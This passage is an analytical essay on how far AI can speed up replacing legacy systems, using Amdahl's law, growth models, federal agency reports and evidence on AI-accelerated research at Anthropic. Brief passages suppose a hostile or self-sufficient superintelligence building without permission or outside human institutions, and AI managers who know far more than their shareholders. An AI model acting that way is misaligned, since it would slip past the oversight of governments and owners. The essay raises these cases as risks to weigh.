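David and Wright also credit factors other than the motor. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, partly because regulation of utilities had largely shifted from towns to states. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Investors were willing to pay for new plants. The forty-year delay depended partly on circumstances, which will be different for AI.

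### Companies staffed by AI

A new company starts with no old software. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company staffed and managed entirely by AIs would also avoid many failures of human management. He assumes the AIs can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25 percent sure that his description of such a company is roughly right.

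He argues first that companies could copy an AI engineer, along with everything it knew about their systems, as often as they could pay for the computing. They could also copy a whole team that worked well together. With human engineers, companies spend years training each one and lose much of her knowledge when she leaves. Management would change even more. No chief executive can follow what 200,000 employees do, but copies of a single AI manager could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to every program.

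The copies could also merge what they learned. A central AI would absorb it from summaries or through changes to its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. Finally, a successful firm could copy itself. Patel quotes Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, who thinks excellent companies don't take over every market because they are made up of people and so can't copy themselves.

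For legacy systems, copying is the most important of these advantages. Naur thought a program died when the team that understood it broke up. An AI firm could keep a copy of the programmer and ask it thirty years later why a rule exists. Since AI developers now retire models within a few years, the firm would have to maintain the old model or pass its understanding on to each successor.

Patel claims such a firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, meaning that no employee would pursue aims other than the firm's. This assumes the AIs reliably share the firm's aims. Copies may also share blind spots, although at Bun separate AI reviewers did catch errors made by the agents that wrote the code. Patel expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. He also thinks markets must remain as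 an outside check, because a very large firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want.

In an interview with Patel, Gwern suggests that companies with a human chief executive might beat wholly AI-run ones, because AIs may be too short-sighted for novel long-term strategies. The bypass argument holds in either case, since a new company with a human chief executive and AI staff would not inherit any COBOL systems.

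Patel argues that if anyone can copy skilled workers, a firm's protection from competitors will come from intellectual property and industry-specific data. That would put newcomers at a disadvantage to old banks and insurers, which have decades of such data, much of it in the systems that newcomers hope to avoid.

### Factories that build factories

AI firms would still rent offices, buy power and order machines from companies that run old systems. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI might build a new physical economy, which they expect would take three stages. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call it a rough research note.

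1. AI directs human manual workers in real time, using phones with cameras and microphones. Workers become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and the number of manual workers doubles as office staff change jobs. Multiplied together and rounded, this gives about ten times today's physical output.
2. Robots take over the manual work, including the work of making robots, so their number can keep doubling without more human labour.
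3. Very small machines take over production, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for robots in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, whose physical capital is worth about twice the value it adds each year, so reproducing that capital would take about two years. Better direction by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second uses a robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice a typical worker's pace, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories takes longer, which raises this estimate to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar settle on roughly a year in their main text, but they end an appendix with "a few years".

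They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, as production gets cheaper with experience. A stock of 100,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than they think had been built by 2025, would have to double about 13 times to reach a billion.

| First doubling time | Doublings before growth speeds up twofold | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Growth never speeds up | 13 years |
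| 1 year | 5 | 8 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 years |
| 3 years | 3 | 17 years |

None of these figures includes delays for permits or ownership disputes. Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes. That argument is reasonable for lithium but not for planning permission, which has no substitute as long as the state enforces it. They cite Tesla's Shanghai factory as evidence that ambitious factories can be built in under a year, but the local government sped up the approvals for it.

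The tenfold gain in the first stage would also do little to bypass existing systems, since it relies on existing workers, workplaces and rules. Davidson and Hadshar concede that its speed would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss natural resource limits and why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in such a race. A government that can hand over land by decree would skip one of the slower steps.

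### Hard problems in the mathematical sense

Some sceptics argue that mathematical limits put all of this out of reach. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion different routes, and each additional city multiplies that number. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if designing intelligence were hard in a similar way, AI would soon stall. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70 percent of its own level.

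Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that an AI could always copy itself to get a successor 100 percent as intelligent, and that Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing. The proofs concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a fully general problem, which practical users seldom need. For example, programmers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

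People can also change a task to suit the machine. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. A small advantage at each step can add up. Gwern calculates that a chess program that wins 94 percent of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

As he persuasively argues, the theorems do not rule out a powerful AI. But accumulated complexity differs from the difficulty of the round-trip problem, which is inherent and would be the same in any society. People made a tax agency's procedures and could abolish them tomorrow. No theorem prevents that, but an AI would not remove the procedures just by being good at solving hard problems.

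Gwern's ways of getting around a hard problem only partly apply to legacy systems. A delivery company can accept a route that is 0.05 percent too long, but a bank cannot be off by 0.05 percent on every balance. Changing the problem amounts to the bypass argument, and it needs somebody's consent. For example, a robot can follow painted lines in a warehouse only if the owner has them painted.

### What a newcomer still needs

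A new company can write all of its own software and still depend on old systems outside it.

| Dependency | Do without it? | Buy access? | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Almost, for a small software firm | Yes, by renting or buying anything from an office to an industrial site | Not the registry that says who owns what, unless the state agrees |
| Electricity | No | Yes, though a very large site may wait years for a grid connection | Yes, for a single site or a group of sites with their own power plants |
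| Money | Only in exchanges between firms that accept each other's credits | Yes, through a bank, at almost any scale | Among willing users, but taxes still fall due in the official currency |
| Legal identity | No, if it wants to own property or sign contracts | Yes, by registering companies, which is cheap even in the thousands | Only if legislatures give AIs a legal status of their own |
| Customers' records | Yes, if it serves only new customers or needs no history | Often, customer by customer, with their permission | For a shop, by starting afresh; for a pension agency, only by migrating the old data |
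| Court enforcement | For small deals, with payment in advance | Yes, including private arbitration, which courts back up | Not across a society without taking over the powers of a government |

Buying access to an existing system is usually easy, and for one firm it may be enough. Depending on that system matters more as the newcomer grows. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines at its Memphis data centre to avoid waiting for the grid, but then needed an air-quality permit for them from the county. It still depended on an old institution, though getting the permit may have been faster than waiting for the grid.

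Rented access can also fail. Synapse, an American company that connected finance apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024. Its records did not match those of the banks that held the money, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings for months. Although the apps were new, customers could not use them to find out how much of the money was theirs.

Legal identity costs little but still requires human involvement. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director to be human. Patel's AI managers could make the decisions and have a person sign them, and one person might sign for hundreds of companies. It is unclear whether courts would accept that this person was doing a director's job.

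The cases differ most in what a new system must do with existing customer records. In Britain and the European Union, a bank must share a customer's account data with another approved firm if the customer asks, so a new bank can collect histories one customer at a time. A pension agency's records determine what it owes, so any replacement system has to take over forty years of contributions exactly. That requires the same checking and switchover that building a new system was supposed to avoid.

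The old system also has to keep running until its last user leaves. Suppose it costs $100 million a year however many people use it. With ten million users, that is $10 each. If eight million move to an AI-built competitor, the cost rises to $50 for each of the remaining two million, who probably have the oldest accounts and the most unusual exceptions. Most people would be better off, but society would pay for both systems for years.

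### A superintelligence that trades with nobody

The best reply to this list is that a superintelligence might not need most of it. If it ran its own mines, power stations and factories, it would not have to buy anything, so it would have little use for money, customers, contracts or the courts that enforce them. It might need only a few square kilometres of desert to start.

This depends on several assumptions about physical technology. Robots would have to do every job in the chain without human help, including repairs in dirt and heat. Together, the machines would have to make all their own parts, including computer chips. The site would also need enough energy and the right minerals, or a way to use common materials instead.

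Making nearly every part is not enough to keep a growing site independent of outside suppliers. Suppose a site worth $1 billion makes 95 percent of its own equipment by value and buys the other 5 percent. Its first doubling requires $50 million of outside parts, which is easy to arrange. The tenth doubling adds $512 billion of equipment and requires about $26 billion of outside parts. The site's purchases grow as fast as it does, so suppliers, customs offices and banks become important again.

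Davidson and Hadshar's later stages would loosen these limits, but they have the least evidence behind them. The two base the idea that complex machines might double in days on a comparison with fruit flies, which they admit are weak and may be unable to follow instructions. Their more cautious comparison is with rats, which take about six weeks to double. Animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone can design a copying machine that also builds power stations, though a superintelligence would be better placed to try than human engineers.

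A friendly superintelligence building in the desert would still need permission from the landowner and the government, but only once, at the start, instead of for every step. That would be a real gain, and a government eager for growth might give its permission quickly. A hostile AI might build without asking. Building in space would also involve governments, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do there.

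AI can avoid the old systems most completely where it doesn't deal with the people who depend on them. But a self-sufficient industry would not get a widow her unpaid pension. To pay it, the AI would need her late husband's work history, a bank account in her name and the authority to decide her claim.

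## Calculating the time saved when some steps stay slow

To pay that widow from a new system, an agency has to write the software, test it, switch over to it and get permission along the way. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others, so the total time saved depends on how long each step took before.

Suppose a project consists of *n* steps that follow one another, and step *i* used to take a time *t*ᵢ. If AI makes that step *s*ᵢ times as fast, the whole project takes

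*T* = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

A step that AI doesn't speed up has *s* = 1, so *T* cannot fall below the total length of these steps, however fast the others become. This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run one instruction after another. Brooks's ceiling on the gain from removing accidental work follows from the same formula if the accidental work takes no time and the rest takes as long as before.

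### A 72-month replacement

A hypothetical agency needs 72 months to replace its benefits system. Its staff spend 30 months understanding the old program and writing the new one, 14 months testing it, 10 months switching over to it, and 18 months getting approvals for money, security and legal compliance.

| Case | Writing | Testing | Cutover | Approval | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
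| Without AI | 30 | 14 | 10 | 18 | 72 | 1 |
| Writing ten times as fast, testing twice as fast | 3 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 38 | 1.9 |
| Instant writing, testing twice as fast | 0 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 35 | 2.1 |
| Writing ten times as fast, everything else twice as fast | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 24 | 3 |

Once writing is ten times faster, making it instantaneous saves only three more months, while halving the time for cutover and approval saves 14 months. Approval took a quarter of the original project but takes nearly half of the faster, 38-month version. An agency that already has good coding agents therefore gains much more from faster committee approval than from a better model.

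A speed-up of 1.9 may matter more than it sounds, because slow projects get cancelled. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that new leaders or a budget cut will stop the project. Its chance of surviving is then 26 percent over 72 months, 49 percent over 38 and 64 percent over 24. AI that nearly halves the time would also nearly double the number of replacements that get finished. This partly supports the reply that slowness causes many of the other problems with modernization, although most of the remaining risk here comes from months spent on steps that faster coding doesn't shorten.

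### Reports from federal agencies

The nearest real comparison is the conversion of old components at US Customs and Border Protection. ExecutiveGov reports the agency's claim as "about 40 percent faster than previously projected", which is ambiguous. It could mean that the work took 40 percent less time, making it about 1.7 times as fast as projected, or that it went at 1.4 times the projected speed, in which case the components that the agency expected to take five to seven years would still take three and a half to five years.

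Either reading is close to the 1.9 in the invented case, but the comparison is rough. The agency measured itself against its own projection, which may have been too cautious. It also split many projects into two-week cycles, which could have saved time without AI.

The components are also part of a much longer project. The agency began moving its systems to the cloud in 2017 and aims to finish all 276 applications by January 2028, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Targets Full Cloud Migration by 2028* (2026). By June 2026 it had moved about 80 percent of the application layer and roughly half of the databases. Before today's coding agents existed, a 2020 investment had already sped up the work significantly, according to a case study by the Technology Modernization Fund, which made the investment and finances IT projects at federal agencies.

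Another customs figure measures labour instead of elapsed time. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cloud Modernization Fuels AI, Screening Capabilities at CBP* estimated that an AI assistant had saved 11,000 hours in 30 days, about the monthly work of 70 full-time staff. Those hours are useful even if no project finishes sooner, but finishing the programming early does not shorten a three-month wait for a cutover date.

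*DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports a bolder claim by the Department of Transportation, equivalent to a speed-up of about 4.3. Amdahl's law implies that if a project now goes 4.3 times as fast, the steps that stayed slow took at most 1/4.3, or 23 percent, of the original time. In the invented agency, cutover and approval alone take 39 percent, which would cap the speed-up at 2.6. So either the department's approvals and installation used to be unusually quick, or they have become quicker too, or the 18 weeks don't include them. The last explanation seems most likely, because the figure is about software development.

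### More code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has much better data. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. It compares each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The study covers autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone and submit finished changes.

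Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that users can install).

Amdahl's law can explain this pattern. If writing code had made up a quarter of the work behind a release and nothing else had changed, writing it 17 times as fast would give 1/(0.75 + 0.25/17), or about 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues similarly attribute the gap to the human effort still needed to review, combine and release code.

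Other explanations are possible. Each release now contains more than twice as many commits, so developers may be putting more into each one. AI also tends to write long-winded code, which inflates the number of lines. And the study does not cover software that companies use only internally, which includes most legacy systems. However, Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces, three of which had gained new apps faster since mid-2025. They found no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. Users' limited time and interest may be another slow step after release.

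### From a project to an economy

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace a slow step. In an economy, people can often buy something else instead, and economists measure how easily they can switch with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher *σ* is, the more easily extra units of one input make up for a shortage of the other.

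Let *X* be the amount of work that AI does and *L* the amount that people do, both equal to 1 at the start. The constant-elasticity production function with equal weights is

*Y* = (½*X*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/(2*X*) + 1/(2*L*)). This is Amdahl's law for two steps of equal length. As *X* grows without limit, 1/(2*X*) approaches zero and output approaches 2*L*, so unlimited AI only doubles output.

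The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example that fits these numbers. In an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, AI that speeds up writing a hundredfold may only double total output, because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings. The article predates GPT-5, and several of its doubts about AI's abilities are out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

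The result changes dramatically with the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output if AI's work grows tenfold | If it grows a thousandfold | If it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | Unlimited |

When the elasticity is below one, human work is indispensable and sets a ceiling, but there is no ceiling at one or above. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software, which would put the ceiling at 26 percent with equal weights, but they warn that the figure may not apply elsewhere. The economist Alwyn Young recently estimated about 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in general. However, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, argues that some objections to very fast growth depend on an elasticity lower than the literature often reports.

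The ceiling also depends on the weights. If AI could do nine tenths of the work instead of half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 10 times the original output. Even a doubling of output equals about 35 years of growth at 2 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly argues that even if regulation or people's preferences keep large areas of an economy in human hands, it could still grow a great deal before hitting the limit.

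### The bottleneck argument

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, extends this to an economy in which machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. As machines multiply, what they produce gets cheaper and its share of total spending falls, as food's share did when farms mechanised, so spending shifts towards the tasks that are still slow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

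In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet it grows at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are indispensable.

Aghion and colleagues then apply the same model to research. With an elasticity below one, a one-time automation of some research tasks produces more ideas but, under their main assumptions, doesn't change the long-run growth rate. With an elasticity of exactly one, the same change raises the growth rate permanently, and growth can explode once machines do a large enough share of the tasks. Above one, growth explodes even without further automation, because human researchers are no longer a necessary input. If machines do every task, growth can explode whatever the elasticity. An elasticity below one therefore delays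 very fast growth until machines do almost all the essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) estimates the delay using US data from the past 70 years. Growth in their model speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 percent a year or more. But by 2040 output is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti warn that these figures will change, mainly because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of the fraction of tasks each industry had automated at different times.

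*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that weak links like these largely explain why AI researchers expect much more growth than economists do. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor blog, 2026) attributes the slow growth in Jones's work almost entirely to an assumed elasticity of 0.2, which stops mattering once the weak links are gone. It also objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model allows new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox, but it doesn't allow a task to be eliminated, which is what people who want to clear away bureaucracy hope to do.

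### Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Amodei

The economist Tyler Cowen expects the slow parts of the economy to dominate. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he argues that much of American output already comes from inefficient sectors that are run by the government or depend on subsidies, and that these sectors won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. He would take a sceptic to a university faculty senate meeting to make the point. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

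He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. Compounded from 2025 to 2060, that makes the economy about 19 percent larger, the same as Jones and Tonetti's figure. The two figures match partly by luck, since half a point a year gives about 8 percent by 2040 and their model gives 4 percent.

Cowen also relies on the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Cowen's version, the worst performer sets the level for everyone, and people will soon be the worst performers. Kremer's original version implies larger gains from AI because it multiplies the quality of all the steps. If each of ten steps goes right 90 percent of the time, the whole product works 35 percent of the time. If AI makes nine of them perfect, that rises to 90 percent. The remaining human step is still the limit, but the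 gain is large, and so is the benefit of improving that step or giving it to a machine.

Cowen's view doesn't depend on AI being weak. In April 2025, two months after that post, he wrote that he considered OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence, and that people would still take a long time to use it properly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reach a similar conclusion by separating four stages that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Benchmarks measure progress in the first stage. The last stage moves at the pace of human and institutional change, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to lag by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Their account fits the TSB migration and the hospital's infusion pumps well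 but fits Bun poorly, since the rewritten program reached millions of devices within months. In Bun's case, however, one company controlled both the program and the product it went into.

They have since made the claim more precise. In a follow-up in September 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. Later that year, in a joint article with several forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This substantial concession means their forecast of slow change applies to AI that organisations adopt as a tool, and gives much less guidance about a superintelligence.

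Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees many of the same obstacles. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these over time. He thinks AI could achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take fifty to a hundred in biology.

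By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that stay slow took at most a tenth of the original time. Clinical trials take far more than a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, so a tenfold speed-up requires shorter trials, which Amodei assumes. He argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than nothing. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Research that produces more effective drugs therefore shortens trials without any change in the rules.

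Amodei discussed slow adoption again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay mainly about the dangers of AI. He accepts that slow adoption gives society some time, but expects start-ups to help older companies adopt AI or take their customers. This repeats the bypass argument, which applies better to a shop than to a pension agency. Amodei also has a commercial interest in fast adoption, and he offers no calculation that others could check.

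### Steps that change length

The calculations so far, including Amdahl's law, the bottleneck models and the 72-month example, all start with a list of steps and how long each one used to take. This is a weakness because AI could lead people to do the steps in a different order, at the same time or not at all. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, has a similar weakness. It uses a single constant to represent how well AI and human labour combine, although its documentation says the real relationship is likely to change over time.

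In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson and his colleagues reported that three scientific programs ran more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, although the usual reading of Amdahl's law implied that such speedups were out of reach. They explained that people use bigger computers to solve bigger problems, and the part that had to run in sequence hardly grew. Likewise, an agency that waits 18 months for one approval could use AI to prepare twenty other system replacements in the meantime. Each would take just as long, but the agency would finish many more of them, provided that the approving office could keep up.

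Steps can also overlap, in which case the project takes as long as its longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Engineers call this chain the critical path. The table shows how the 38-month case changes when the agency handles the remaining steps differently.

| Change | Months | Speed-up over 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval starts on the first day and runs alongside writing and testing | 28 | 2.6 |
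| The same, with approval and cutover each taking half as long | 15 | 4.8 |
| Approval takes one six-month round instead of three, because the first application answers every objection | 26 | 2.8 |
| The office approves this type of project in advance, so nobody waits | 20 | 3.6 |

None of these changes requires faster coding, but AI makes several of them easier. To start their review on the first day, officials need something to review, and an agent could give them a working prototype that week. It could also read past refusals and predict the objections. Abolishing the step takes more than a better application. Either someone with authority has to agree, as Pennsylvania's governor did when he waived procedures for Interstate 95, or a new organisation has to start without the step.

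In an early example, the US Army opened an automated security check for software in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Navy, Army Leaders Push Business System Modernization to Boost Readiness* (2026) quotes a general who said that secure code "can pass in minutes", but the check had been open for only six days when she spoke, so there were hardly any results. The Army also wants to drop steps from its approvals for using radio frequencies, which take 75 to 180 days, but a person will still approve every request. The wait could shrink to days if paperwork takes most of that time, but automation will save much less if requests mostly wait for that person's approval.

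Slow steps can also get longer. Suppose an office can decide 20 applications a month, and applications arrive at random. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(20 − *a*) months, where *a* is the number that arrive each month. With 16 arrivals, the average wait is a quarter of a month, or about a week. If AI raises arrivals to 19, an increase of less than a fifth, the wait quadruples to a month. At 20 or more, the queue never stops growing. If the office used AI to decide 25 a month, the average wait with 19 arrivals would be about five days. So Amdahl's law can overestimate the time saved as well as underestimate it.

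### How one could tell

An agency that recorded the start and end of each step could tell which of these is happening. If AI only speeds up the technical work, approval will take a growing share of the total, and no project will finish in less time than the slow steps used to take. In the invented agency, cutover and approval used to take 28 months, so a similar project that finished in 20 months would show that somebody had shortened, overlapped or removed those steps.

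Saving time would not prove that a change was wise, because dropping a safeguard also saves time. The agency would need to show that outages, wrong payments and successful appeals had not become more common. The figures would need to cover several years and many projects, and the projects should be similar in size and risk, because agencies may give AI the easy ones first.

The GitHub data allow a rough version of this test. Autocomplete raised the number of lines by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent, while supervised agents raised lines by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent. In both cases, each doubling of the code written came with about 6 percent more releases. One would expect a higher figure for the agents if they had shortened the later steps, and so far the data show no sign of that. However, supervised agents date only from early 2025, and organisations usually take longer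 to change their procedures than to install a tool.

A superintelligence could write the software in an afternoon, rehearse the cutover overnight, and answer the reviewers' questions as fast as they asked them. But if the agency's auditors insist on seeing the new system get through one real year-end before it replaces the old one, the project could still take up to a year. Compared with 72 months, that may be no more than a sixfold speed-up, however intelligent the AI is. The auditors might instead accept a replay of the last ten year-ends, which would take minutes. Whether they should depends on how closely next year will resemble the last ten, and they might reasonably ask for evidence of that from someone other than the AI that built the system.

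## How old systems and slow institutions affect catastrophic risk

Waiting a year for auditors is a drawback when building a benefits system, but the delay could be useful if the project were dangerous. Some people therefore hope that slow institutions will help prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of people's control over their own future. They argue that slow institutions limit how widely anyone can use a dangerous AI and leave time to respond. They also think inefficiency protects people from abuse of power, because a ruler who needs thousands of officials can't do whatever he likes. Other people think old systems make a catastrophe more likely because those systems are full of security holes.

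Delay makes people safer only if it holds up the danger more than the defence. For example, if a dangerous use of AI becomes possible in 24 months and a good defence against it takes 30, people will be without that defence for six months.

| What slow institutions delay | Danger arrives (month) | Defence ready (month) | Months without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Only the danger, by a year | 36 | 30 | 0 |
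| Both, by a year | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| Only the defence, by a year | 24 | 42 | 18 |

### The Texas pause

In 2026 Texas showed that ordinary procedure can slow the growth of AI. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the state's main power grid, and said none could move forward until it was finished. The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90 percent of the requests were for data centres.

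ERCOT stopped its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The order covered data centres of every type and size in ERCOT's queue. But it probably did not apply to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Data centres already running could keep operating.

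In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state had resumed issuing them by 16 November, which led to a widely shared story that the whole freeze was over. But as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). A longer stop may follow, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.

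*Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN report that a quarter of America's planned AI construction is due in Texas. If the pause had delayed all of it by four months and no projects had moved elsewhere, the average delay to planned construction nationwide would have been one month. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of the requests were speculative. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects (302 gigawatts of demand) from its first study and put only 204 (66 gigawatts) in the top tier.

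The state got information through the pause that it had failed to get earlier. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the state's utility commission had previously asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Once projects could lose their connection for refusing, 95 percent of those in the audit responded to a survey of more than 250 questions. But KEDT reports that by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they might agree to have their answers published.

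Abbott's list of topics included subsidies, electricity, water, noise and ownership, but not what the AI would be able to do, so the pause delayed a data centre for medical research as much as one for training a dangerous model. Still, it is evidence that a government can slow AI's physical growth within a day when it controls something AI companies need.

### Research inside the laboratories

A company that already has the computers it needs can use AI to improve AI without waiting for a new grid connection, a maintenance window or an outside committee's approval. Because the company is its own most important customer, slow adoption of AI elsewhere barely affects this work.

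Anthropic says that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. None of the work was fully autonomous. The figure depends on a Claude model's judgement of how much Claude did, and it doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

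The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation into the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, for which METR had access to the company's internal data and staff. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that AI, rather than faster growth in computing power for training, caused most of the acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

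In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Amdahl's law can explain why the rate of progress rose much less. If AI made half of the research 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. But staff may also overestimate their gains, and the two figures cover different periods.

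The amount of code that researchers write is no better a guide. METR (2026) shows that an eightfold rise in code output fits two very different situations. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast while other work holds researchers back, or it may have sped up much less while extra code is very valuable.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to tell by how much.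 The case for acceleration also relies heavily on unreleased models. As thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. On 10 November the company said in a filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects, not on what it had observed in current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought that these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning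 threshold.

Faster research makes slow oversight more dangerous, because bureaucracy delays the safeguards while models keep improving. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, models will advance as much in the 18 months it takes to write a regulation as they once would have in 34 months.

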